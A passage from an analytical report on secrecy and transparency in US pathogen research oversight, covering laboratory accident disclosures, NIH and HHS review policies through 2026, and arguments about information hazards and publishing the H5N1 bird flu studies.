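The best-known case to come out despite federal secrecy happened at Texas A&M University. In February 2006 a worker helped clean a chamber in which researchers exposed mice to airborne *Brucella*, and caught brucellosis. She was ill for weeks before doctors identified the disease in April. The university should have notified the CDC immediately but did not.

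At that stage the FOIA exemption made no difference, because the CDC had no report to disclose. Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a campaign group collecting accident records from American universities, requested records from the university instead. Texas A&M is a state institution, so the Texas Public Information Act gives the public a right to its records. The university reported the infection to the CDC in April 2007, a year late, as the documents were about to come out. In June Hammond published more documents, showing that blood tests had indicated exposure to *Coxiella burnetii*, the cause of Q fever, in three other workers. The university had not reported those apparent exposures either.

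The CDC then acted quickly, suspending all select agent research at the university at the end of June. Its inspectors found further violations, and in early 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. The CDC had the power to do all of this in April 2006 but lacked only the information, which it got because an outsider asked for internal emails and forms.

Public records requests work only where the laboratory belongs to a state with a strong records law and somebody thinks to ask. A private university that had the same accident would not have had to release its records.

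Katsnelson (2007), in *Biosafety accidents on the rise*, recounted that the Associated Press had counted more than 100 incidents at American laboratories between 2003 and that autumn, some of which the laboratories had not reported as required. Laboratories reported 36 accidents and lost shipments in roughly the first nine months of 2007, double the number for 2004. Katsnelson linked the rise to the growing number of laboratories, but the Texas case had also just shown biosafety officers the consequences of failing to report, which may have led them to report more. The government cited the 2002 law in refusing to release the reports under FOIA.

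### What USA Today found

USA Today's reporters used Hammond's approach on a much larger scale, and by 2015 they had more than 20,000 pages of internal safety records and incident reports from laboratories across the country. In Georgia, an air hose came off the respirator of an animal caretaker working with a deadly bird flu virus. In Colorado, a worker shipped live *Burkholderia pseudomallei* to a colleague in a lower-level laboratory without making sure that the bacteria were dead. Neither accident infected anybody.

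Many institutions resisted disclosure. The University of Hawaii, a state university, cited the federal law as one reason for withholding records of safety violations. It also wrote that, as a participant in the Federal Select Agent Program, it could not disclose its place in a scheme for laboratories with repeated failings, though it called that place something to be "proud" of. But both agencies that run the program say the law does not prevent laboratories from discussing their regulatory problems, as long as they don't reveal security details such as the location of keys.

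The *Brucella* case in Louisiana shows that secrecy can also mislead Congress. The program told Congress in an annual report that it had imposed a $425,000 penalty on an unnamed laboratory after a cow became infected. The reporters searched agricultural statistics for states with brucellosis in 2008, noticed that Louisiana had been free of it since 2000, and traced the case to Louisiana State University. The university first denied breaking federal rules and said that nobody was sure the strain was its own. Federal and state investigation reports contained no such doubt. They also recorded that infected cattle from the experiments had gone to slaughter for human consumption. The scientist in charge replied that program inspectors had approved this procedure at every inspection.

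The reporters also learned that nobody had ever paid the penalty. The university appealed, the USDA dropped the fine, and the department never corrected its statement to Congress. An official said the report should have described the penalty as a proposed fine. This may have been an honest mistake, but if the report had named the laboratory, the university would have had a strong reason to point it out. The exemption did not cause the error, because Congress had the right to demand the name, but apparently nobody there asked for it. The reports contained little for members to ask about. Greenewald (2017), who runs a website of government documents called The Black Vault, posted the reports for 2002 to 2015, which came to 39 pages in total.

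### The same accident in two files

*Accident With 1918 Pandemic Virus Raises Questions About Pathogen Research*, published by the investigative news site The Intercept, draws on more than 5,500 pages of NIH documents obtained through FOIA, including 18 years of incident reports. The Intercept's reporters requested some of the documents themselves, and Hammond and Lynn Klotz, a researcher at an arms control centre, supplied others.

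One report concerned a ferret bite at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in Manhattan. On the Friday before Labor Day in 2011, the ferret bit a researcher's thumb through two pairs of gloves and broke the skin. The laboratory had infected the animal three days earlier with a recombinant strain of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed at least 20 million people. The researcher squeezed blood from the wound, washed it, showered and left. A doctor gave him a flu shot and an antiviral drug, and an administrator checked that he lived alone before sending him home to quarantine for a week. He was to take his temperature twice a day and wear a respirator if he fell ill and had to go out for care. He did not fall ill.

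Specialists disagreed about the response. Influenza usually spreads through the air, and an NIH spokesman said that a bite did not meet the definition of a high-risk exposure, so the researcher did not need a dedicated isolation facility. Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, thought that Mount Sinai had acted appropriately but that nobody should experiment with the 1918 virus. Simon Wain-Hobson of the Pasteur Institute worried that even a risk of 0.1% would be too high given the consequences. The public did not learn of the 2011 incident for about a decade.

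Mount Sinai had reported the bite to both the select agent regulators and the NIH. The statute exempts notifications submitted under the select agent rules from disclosure, which covers the regulators' copy. The NIH belongs to the same federal department, but it could release its copy because it had received it under its own guidelines. If the ferret had carried an unmodified bird flu virus, the only federal report would probably have been the secret one. The public could read about the accident because the virus was genetically modified, which has little to do with the security risk or the danger to Manhattan.

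The NIH files include institutions' own explanations of their accidents. After a needlestick involving a mouse infected with tuberculosis at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2020, a biosafety officer wrote that the root cause was the "natural instinct of an animal to be uncooperative", and also mentioned incomplete restraint. At Washington University in St. Louis, a researcher pricked herself while working with chikungunya virus in a BSL-3 laboratory and reported it only when she became ill. In the 18 years of records, The Intercept found no case of the NIH withdrawing funding over a violation. Critics point out that the NIH funds the research it oversees.

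### The draft policy of August 2026

On August 19, 2026, the NIH proposed to replace its guidelines and make public reporting the normal practice. *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to unmodified microbes that cause human disease, as well as genetically modified ones, toxins and prions. The new rules would apply to all such biomedical laboratory research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever funds the project. The university would have to report its needlestick with unmodified tuberculosis. The company studying MERS with its own money would still not be covered, and the NIH has asked for ideas on how to encourage such institutions to comply voluntarily.

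Institutional biosafety committees would have to notify the NIH within 24 hours, and send a full report within 30 days, of:

- any confirmed or possible laboratory-acquired infection;
- any loss of containment that could put the community at risk;
- any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including potential exposures;
- any exposure at BSL-2 that needs treatment specific to the microbe;
- any violation of the policy, such as starting work without the committee's approval.

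Laboratories would report less serious events, such as most bites and scratches at BSL-2, only to the committee. Minor spills of low-risk microbes would generally need no report.

The larger change is in who can read the reports. As NIH (2026) explains in a table comparing the old and new rules, incident reports are now available through FOIA, whereas under the draft each institution would have to post all of them on a public website, including those that never go to the NIH. They would stay there for at least five years, together with the NIH's reply where there was one. (Since June 2025 institutions have already had to post their committees' minutes.)

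Under the incident template that NIH (2026) drafted to accompany the policy, institutions would report in plain language and give a timeline, a root cause and the corrective action. They could black out trade secrets, private information and details that would directly compromise security. They could not black out facts that are already public, including the names of select agents that the laboratory is known to work with. They would also have to leave out room numbers and workers' names.

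If the technician's university in the invented tularemia case receives NIH money, it would have to post a page giving its own name, the lead scientist's name, the bacterium and its explanation of the accident. That would reveal much more than counting the accident among 273 anonymous releases. The select agent regulators would still have to withhold their own copy of the report, but subsection (h) would not prevent the university from publishing its own account, because the subsection binds federal agencies.

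One sentence in the draft could weaken the policy. It allows research that another federal agency also regulates to "proceed under the oversight" of that agency once the research has the necessary approvals. A university might argue that this exempts its select agent work from the reporting rules. The template has boxes to tick if the institution has also told the CDC or the USDA, which suggests that such work is not exempt, but the final policy should make this clear.

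The draft also requires some incidents to be published and lets others stay confidential, but the line between them is unclear. Institutions could voluntarily report near misses to a new National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center, which would remove identifying details. The NIH would not use these reports to punish anyone unless the incident had led to an infection or an environmental release. But a BSL-2 needlestick that needs only first aid could count as a near miss, and the draft also treats it as a lower-risk incident that the university must post online. The post would omit the worker's name but include their job title and the lead scientist's name, so if a laboratory had only one graduate student, everybody would know who was involved. Workers already leave many small accidents unreported because they seem trivial or embarrassing, and a public web page for each one could easily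 discourage reporting further. The case for publishing is much stronger for BSL-3 and BSL-4 incidents, which pose a greater risk to the neighbours.

The NIH accepted comments until October 19, 2026. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, scheduled a public discussion of US biosafety rules for November 5 (Brookings' *US biosafety policy and regulations* (2026)). The policy would take effect six months after the NIH publishes a final version, so the current guidelines will apply until at least April 2027.

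## What is made public about reviews of high-risk research

Outsiders have seen little of the reviews of proposed experiments, which take place before the work begins, when officials can still refuse funding or require a safer method. The strictest American review applied to research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are microbes that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent, and that would probably spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death if they escaped.

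The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH and the CDC, set up this review in 2017. Two studies published in 2012 had described H5N1 bird flu modified to spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of people. In the fall of 2014 the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. HHS ended its pause by adopting the review framework.

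### A bird flu proposal, step by step

Most of what outsiders know about the review procedure comes from two GAO audits, *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) and *High Risk Research* (2026). Suppose a university virologist in 2022 wants to know which mutations would let a new strain of bird flu spread between ferrets. She applies to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that funds most research of this kind. The NIH keeps her application confidential, so outsiders normally hear of the project only if it wins funding and appears in RePORTER, the NIH's public database of grants.

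Her university has to approve the work too. Its institutional biosafety committee, which must include people from the community, checks the containment level, the facilities and the training. If the project involves one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, an institutional review entity also considers whether anyone could misuse the research. The same people can serve on both bodies. UNT Health in Texas does this but leaves the community members out of the review entity, according to its *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026). In 2022 an outsider who wanted the biosafety committee's minutes had to ask for them.

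At the NIH, peer reviewers judge the science and point out biohazards. A NIAID program officer then looks for work that may need department-level review, and an institute committee decides whether to refer it. Applicants can accept the referral, submit a new proposal, or change or drop the experiments that caused concern. If they change the experiments, the department's panel never sees the proposal and nobody counts it as a referral. That may well be the best outcome for safety, but outsiders can't tell how often it happens.

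Emails about a review occasionally become public years later. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how an ad hoc NIH committee in 2016 handled a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The group thinks the vetting was informal and relied on assumptions. Its interpretation is hostile, and the case predates the 2017 framework, but the public knew nothing of the committee's discussion until the emails came out.

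If NIAID refers the proposal, it goes to a panel that HHS's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) coordinates. The panel applies eight published criteria, including whether the microbe could credibly cause a pandemic, whether the benefits justify the risks, whether a safer method could answer the question equally well, and whether the laboratory can work safely. HHS officials told GAO that, to judge laboratory safety, the panel looks at the institution's record of following biosafety rules, which people living nearby mostly can't see. The panel then advises NIAID, which can reject the advice.

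HHS published its review criteria and a list of the disciplines that the review panel must represent, such as biosafety, law and ethics. It did not publish who sat on the panel, what qualifications they had or how they applied the criteria. GAO's auditors could not tell whether the panel had enough technical expertise because HHS would not give them enough information about the panel's members.

Officials gave three reasons for this. Staff had faced threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, publishing details of an assessment might compromise the applicant's intellectual property, and reviewers criticise a proposal more frankly in private.

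The threats are a serious reason to withhold names, but HHS could have described the members' qualifications without identifying anyone. The panel's chair eventually told GAO that the members were HHS officials with suitable expertise, and the CDC confirmed that the Federal Select Agent Program was represented. Intellectual property matters much less once a project has won funding, because the NIH then publishes a description of it. Each reviewer's remarks must stay private for discussion to be frank, but HHS could still publish the decision and the main reasons for it. GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS publish the information that was not sensitive. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

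### The four referrals

ASPR's *Research Reviews* briefly describes the four projects the panel reviewed. The first two concerned the transmission of bird flu viruses. The NIH had funded both in 2013, and the pause had interrupted them. The panel reviewed them in 2018, found no equally good method that carried less risk, and approved both with changes. The third, reviewed in 2019, was part of the work of a network of influenza research centres. The NIH funded the project except for its work on enhanced pathogens.

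The fourth proposal went to the panel in 2024. It consisted mainly of work on enhanced pathogens, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, and the NIH funded none of it. ASPR does not name the microbe, the institution or the experiment, because the NIH doesn't release proposals that it turns down. The public can look up the two bird flu projects that the panel allowed, but not the refused one, which would show more clearly where the panel drew the line. The secrecy also hurts other researchers, who can't learn from the refusal what to avoid.

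Official accounts of the 2019 decision have also changed. On an older version of the page, HHS wrote that the panel had found some of the work on enhanced pathogens acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIAID then chose to spend the money on other approaches. GAO gave much the same account in 2023. ASPR now writes that the panel found this part of the project "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed". Both accounts could be true, since a proposal that needs more safeguards is not acceptable as it stands. But readers of the older version would think that the panel had approved the work and NIAID had been more cautious, while readers of the current one would think that the panel had rejected it. The panel's written recommendation would settle the matter, but HHS has released only summaries.

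### Why the number four is hard to interpret

Four referrals in about seven years could mean that scientists rarely propose such work, or that agencies failed to refer some of it. The panel could review only what a funding agency sent it, and every referral came through the NIH. The framework covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but HHS never defined the phrase. One expert told GAO that some people could take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials said the criteria were clear, yet NIAID had written its own guidance, which advised staff to refer doubtful cases.

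The definition was also narrow, leaving out natural strains, surveillance and much vaccine production. In early 2023 a federal advisory board warned that the definition could miss pathogens that were only moderately transmissible or virulent, as the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reported. The board also wanted the reviews to be more transparent.

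According to GAO's 2026 audit, NIH officials said the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 listed dual-use agents between December 2017 and June 2024. The yearly figures overlap because most grants run for several years. They also don't show how many experiments were dangerous, since they would include a project that only tests a drug against a listed agent. Still, outsiders can now at least ask how the NIH sorted several hundred projects and referred four.

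Under the dual-use policies, HHS agencies reported twice a year to the president's homeland security adviser, but the information in these reports was not made public. The agencies had to give the number of projects using the listed agents, how many were likely to produce any of seven worrying effects, and how many counted as "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that somebody could directly misapply to do serious harm. They also summarised the risks of those projects and the safeguards against them.

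The agencies' explanations for not publishing this information were fairly weak. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told GAO that nobody required them to publish it. ASPR and the NIH pointed to the general descriptions of their procedures on their websites. But ASPR and CDC officials also said they would support publishing general information, such as how many proposals agencies had reviewed and how many they had turned down because of the risk. The CDC wanted to consider security and private or proprietary information first, which is sensible, though a yearly total seems unlikely to help an attacker.

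The FDA could have reported its own figures in two sentences. It had never refused a pathogen project because of the research risks, and by December 2024 it had funded no dual-use research of concern and no work on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Readers might find the first fact reassuring or alarming, but neither fact would help anybody make a weapon.

GAO judged HHS against a standard it first used for nuclear safety in 2008, under which an oversight body should give key information, "as applicable", to those most affected by its work. In this case, GAO took that to mean the researchers who apply and the public. The words "as applicable" allow considerable discretion, and GAO left HHS to decide what was too sensitive to share. It recommended that HHS share, and regularly update, the outcomes of reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the total number of higher-risk projects. HHS again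 neither agreed nor disagreed. It promised "public transparency" once the government had a new policy, and GAO lists this recommendation as open too.

### What the posted minutes reveal

Biosafety committees have become more open. Institutions subject to the NIH's guidelines must post the minutes of every biosafety committee meeting held on or after June 1, 2025, as soon as the committee approves them. The NIH also publishes the names of the members of all committees registered with it, so anyone can find out who reviews work with deadly viruses at a university. HHS, however, kept the names of its own review panel secret for fear of threats.

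NIH (2026) posted detailed minutes of its own committee's meeting of June 3, 2026. Nine members attended, two of them unaffiliated with the NIH. One proposal was to study Ebola and Marburg viruses at BSL-4, in cells, mice and macaques. The minutes name the lead scientist, list the strains and state that the laboratory received its current stocks in 2014. Reviewers asked for a list of the cell lines and noted that the vaccine works against only one of the viruses. The Federal Select Agent Program would not release much of this information about a registered site.

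The minutes are much less informative about misuse and pandemic risk, which the committee usually covered in a line or two. At the same meeting it approved a plan to infect pregnant guinea pigs with Lassa and Junin viruses, which cause haemorrhagic fevers. A form had flagged the work as involving synthetic biology, but the minutes record, without explanation, that this raised no further concern. They then record that the committee had no dual-use concerns with "this clinical protocol", although the study involved no patients. The phrase fits an earlier agenda item, a gene therapy trial, so somebody probably copied the sentence from there. The minutes don't show whether the members discussed dual-use risks carefully.

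The committee approved this work, the Ebola and Marburg project and another with bird flu "pending IRE review", meaning the institutional review entity still had to consider them. The posting rule covers only biosafety committees, so the public record of experiments that might start a pandemic ends before the most relevant review.

The draft biosafety policy of August 2026 includes a compulsory template for minutes and would put incident reports online. The template would help if it required reasons rather than a ticked box, which would just standardise the copied sentence. According to NIH, the draft would also require institutions to keep a current list of committee members on their websites.

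### The July 2026 policy

In May 2025 an executive order required the White House science office to rewrite the rules for high-risk research. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers research on a biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it evade immunity, drugs or detection, extending it to new hosts, and recreating an extinct microbe. The policy applies to any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied largely on lists.

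The virologist's ferret experiment would probably fall under the ban, in which case she could no longer get federal money for it. If she proposed an experiment that only might have one of these outcomes, her university would send the funding agency a risk-benefit assessment and a safety plan. A new independent, government-wide panel would then advise on whether the research fell under the ban.

Specialists disagree about how the policy's wording will work in practice. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules and thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks its purpose is to chill all research on infectious disease. The same article reports that the NIH and other funders suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half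 of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Published decisions would let people see which of these critics was right. They would also give scientists the precedents they will need to apply a phrase as loose as "significant negative societal consequences".

The government has promised this kind of openness. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented the policy as fulfilling his pledge of "strong and transparent oversight". ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* calls the new panel "public-facing", but the text of the policy commits the government to less openness than these statements suggest.

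| Information | Who receives it | What the policy promises the public |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's recommendations | The funding agency | An annual report, with exceptions |
| Agencies' yearly reports on the projects reviewed | The president's science, national security and budget officials | Nothing |
| Researchers' written statements on whether their work falls under the policy | The funding agency and, for some proposals, the panel and the budget office | Nothing |
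| Non-federally funded work of this kind at federally funded institutions | The funding agency, then the White House | Nothing |
| Names of the panel's members | Not stated | Not stated |

The annual report is an improvement on the 2017 framework, which required nothing so regular. It may also have many more projects to cover, since the old panel reviewed four and the new one could start with dozens if all the suspended projects go to it. But the panel must avoid releasing anything that might compromise national security, the safety and security of research, confidential business information, sensitive personal information or intellectual property. If it reads these exceptions narrowly, it could publish at least as much as ASPR has about the bird flu projects, along with the grounds for each recommendation, but a broad reading could exclude almost any description of an experiment. The panel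 edits its own report, and the policy gives outsiders no way to challenge what it leaves out.

The policy clearly requires the panel to publish only one of the three things GAO asked for, the outcomes of reviews, and only as recommendations. The safeguards and the total number of higher-risk projects could still go only to the White House, as before. The panel can audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered. These audits could show whether risky proposals are being missed, which GAO could not establish under the old system. The policy doesn't require the panel to publish the audit results, though publishing an error rate would disclose nothing about any experiment.

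Universities may ask members of their review entities to sign non-disclosure agreements. The policy also encourages universities to include local residents, so a resident might read the full risk assessment for a nearby laboratory and be unable to discuss it with their neighbours. That is frustrating, but probably better than having no local resident on the review entity, as at UNT Health, because a resident bound to silence can still object, vote and ask awkward questions. But the arrangement does little for accountability to everybody else, who would have to trust that person's judgement without knowing what they had seen.

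The public will probably learn least about privately funded research. The ban applies only to federal money, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would need new legislation. A university that receives federal life sciences funds could therefore run a banned type of experiment with a donor's money. It would have to report the work every year to its main federal funder, which would treat the report as proprietary business information "as appropriate". A company with no federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. At an institution with NIH support, the biosafety committee's posted minutes might reveal an experiment that involved genetic modification, whoever paid for it, but only if someone read the minutes and recognised what they described.

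### What agencies have done so far

Agencies had until October 18, 2026, to set up the panel and until November 17 to issue guidance to research institutions. In early December ASPR still listed no reviews for 2026. It had announced that a federally funded research centre would run the panel, to protect the panel's independence, but had not named the centre or any members, and promised further details "at a later date". No guidance from any agency could be found either. The delay also holds up research, because under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) the flagged projects stay paused until the guidance and the panel are in place.

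Universities and other institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their review entities and appoint an official contact. They must also write procedures for identifying dangerous gain-of-function research, and without federal guidance each will have to decide what the phrase covers. A cautious university might flag every tuberculosis project while another flags none. The policy doesn't require universities to publish their procedures or decisions, so few people would notice the difference.

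## The case for secrecy: protecting sites and dangerous knowledge

Officials usually defend secrecy about pathogen research on security grounds, with two separate arguments. The first is that a public record of who holds which pathogen, how they guard it and how their precautions have failed would help a thief or saboteur. The second is that some research results could help people start an epidemic without stealing anything. The first argument does not justify withholding research results, and neither automatically justifies withholding information about an accident.

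### Why Congress kept the list private

The argument for keeping sites secret entered American law after the anthrax letters. In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five of them died, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one sorting centre in New Jersey stayed closed until 2005.

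Congress responded in 2002 by tightening control over the people and places that handle such microbes. Under the U.S. Code, a registered laboratory may give access to select agents only to people with a legitimate need. It must send their names to the attorney general, who checks them against criminal, immigration and national security databases. Requiring every holder to register also creates a national database of registered sites, and the act's FOIA exemptions cover it because it would be very useful to a thief.

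Without a list, an attacker who wants a virulent strain of anthrax has to work out which of the country's many microbiology laboratories have one, and every inquiry risks drawing attention to him. With the government's database, he could compare all 230 registered sites, and if he also had the sites' records of lost vials and failed alarms, he could pick the worst guarded. Because he needs only one site, the danger from publishing the list depends on the weakest site, not the average one.

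Even if many of these facts are already public, a published list would save an attacker the time and expertise needed to find and combine them. Congress seems to have recognized this, because the statute protects compilations of registration data as well as the individual forms. A government that withholds a list can still publish it later if it turns out to be harmless, but it can't withdraw a published list that turns out to be useful to terrorists.

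Some outsiders have wanted such weapons. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the Meselson Center at the American research institute RAND, describes an anthrax programme that al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, began after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory and started growing the bacterium, but never carried out its plan. A list of sites that already held anthrax could have helped such a group.

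### How well the evidence fits

The attack that prompted the law was probably carried out by someone who did not need a list to find anthrax spores. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Investigators considered more than 1,000 people, and in 2007 genetic tests led them to a single batch of spores that Ivins had made and looked after. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

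The attribution to Ivins is open to doubt, because a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). But the committee agreed that the spores were mostly of the Ames strain. That strain was isolated in Texas in 1981 and sent to the Army institute, and the Justice Department knew of no natural outbreak of it since. Even someone who doubts Ivins's guilt has good reason to think the spores came from a laboratory's stock.

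The 2001 anthrax letters are strong evidence for background checks, good inventories and a database that investigators can search. Access to the Ames strain was one criterion investigators used to identify suspects. The letters give much weaker support to hiding accident reports from the public, since nothing in the case suggests that the attacker learned anything from one. But this was a single attack, and the next attacker might be an outsider.

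Another difficulty is that many laboratories disclose what they hold. Scientists want credit for their work, and their papers name the institution, the microbe and often the strain. Official documents are sometimes just as open. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints a federal advisory board's findings, which name the University of Wisconsin and Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands as the institutions behind two disputed bird flu experiments and state that the work involved a select agent. The Justice Department's summary names the Army institute and the batch of spores. The 2002 act probably didn't forbid this, since the information came from a criminal investigation, but it would be just as useful to a thief.

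Published papers are still a poor substitute for the database. A paper from 2018 shows what a laboratory was working with a few years earlier, and the laboratory may have emptied its freezer since. Companies and diagnostic laboratories publish less than universities do. The case for keeping the full inventory private is sound because an attacker would learn much more from a complete, current list of addresses and strains than from a search of the literature, while neighbours could learn most of what they need from something less detailed.

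The case for secrecy is weaker for accidents. Most accident reports describe biosafety failures, such as a torn glove or an animal that moved, and these details would not help anyone break into a laboratory. The account of the 2011 ferret bite at Mount Sinai covered the gloves, the wound and the researcher's quarantine at home. The only detail that might have interested a thief was that the school had a strain of the 1918 influenza virus, and officials could have removed it and released the rest.

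Reports of thefts and losses are more sensitive, because a site that can't account for its vials may not notice when one goes missing. Officials could remove the sensitive passage or publish after the laboratory has fixed the fault. The act instead fully exempts notifications of thefts, losses and accidents from disclosure. Lawmakers may have thought a full exemption simpler, but the security argument doesn't require it.

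### When true information is dangerous

The argument for keeping dangerous knowledge secret starts from the observation that true information can do harm. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) named these risks and sorted them into types, several of which apply to pathogen research.

A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a skilled person needs. Sometimes just showing that something is possible encourages others to try. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many known possibilities is the most dangerous. Attackers have a huge number of options, and experts who publicly debate the worst ones narrow the search for them. Removing the data from a paper therefore leaves the idea in place, and a public dispute about the removal draws attention to it.

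Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not try to weigh them against the benefits of openness. He warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because people take an interest in what others try to hide. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue against placing each discovery somewhere on a line between openness and secrecy, because the danger depends on who might use it. A state with its own weapons scientists could probably rediscover a simple but dangerous fact, so hiding it mainly hinders defenders. If the worry is a large number of unskilled people, even an easy discovery may be worth keeping secret, since many of them would never make it on their own.

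They recommend considering how much a result adds to what is already available, and whether it supplies the hardest remaining piece. They also want scientists to ask these questions before starting an experiment, and to choose the form of disclosure that most disadvantages the people they fear. When nobody can tell how dangerous a result is, they lean towards caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

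In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone would try the same thing with smallpox, a related virus that infects humans. Others thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues think that a disclosure with such a terrible worst case needs a stronger justification.

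The other case concerned botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. In 2013 scientists reported what looked like a new type that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no known treatment. Withholding the sequence also kept most other laboratories from looking for a treatment. When some of them eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The danger that had prompted the secrecy was much smaller than it seemed, and the secrecy had delayed this discovery.

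### Why one publisher can defeat many careful ones

Even if nearly every scientist handles dangerous results with care, one who judges differently can undo the others' restraint. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) illustrate this problem with an invented case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. A research group accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most members think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and, meaning no harm, mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

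In their model, several people each judge whether publishing something would do more good than harm. The true answer is the same for all of them, but each person's estimate of the net benefit includes a random error, and each publishes if their estimate is positive. If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of mistaking a harmful publication for a beneficial one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

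Now suppose that publication would be harmful, with a true value of −1, and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then *p* is about 16%, and the formula gives these results:

| People able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

When any member of a group can publish alone, the most optimistic member makes the decision, even though the group's average estimate may be excellent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should publish only if they expect the benefits to exceed the harms by some margin. In a version of the model where publications are as likely to be good as bad, two people should each publish only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people only if it exceeds 1. Discussing the matter first can also help, unless the discussion would itself disclose the information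 in question.

The model assumes that scientists' errors are independent. They probably are not, because scientists in one field share training and journals, and the risk would then rise more slowly with the number of scientists than the table suggests. The same logic works in reverse where everyone has a veto, because the most timid member can block a useful publication. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, complains that people cite the curse especially when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

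The most important assumption behind the unilateralist's curse is that everyone is acting for the common good. That may be fair for a group of virologists deciding whether to publish a sequence. It is not safe for an institution deciding whether to admit an accident, because the institution would bear the embarrassment while other people bear some of the risk. A whistle-blower at the University of Louisville acted unilaterally, and the university then found three incidents that it should have reported. Applying the curse to such cases would give institutions a respectable reason to silence an employee who was right.

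### The two bird flu papers

The best-documented attempt to withhold scientific results concerned the H5N1 experiments that later led to the American review of enhanced pathogens. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus contagious between laboratory mammals. He submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, submitted one to *Nature* that reached the same general conclusion by a different method. The idea was already public when officials began to consider secrecy, so they could only withhold the data.

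The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. The board could make recommendations but, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out, had no legal power over publication.

On December 20, 2011, the government announced the board's unanimous advice to publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented and reported that the journals were cautious but might comply. The government promised to find a way to give the full details to scientists who legitimately needed them. The board feared deliberate misuse most, but Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu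 Studies* reported that it also worried that full publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely.

On January 20, 2012, the researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work. Eleven days later, the board's members explained their reasoning in *Science*. They judged that full publication would do more harm than good, and that scientists had a duty to act with some humility about their power to create new microbes.

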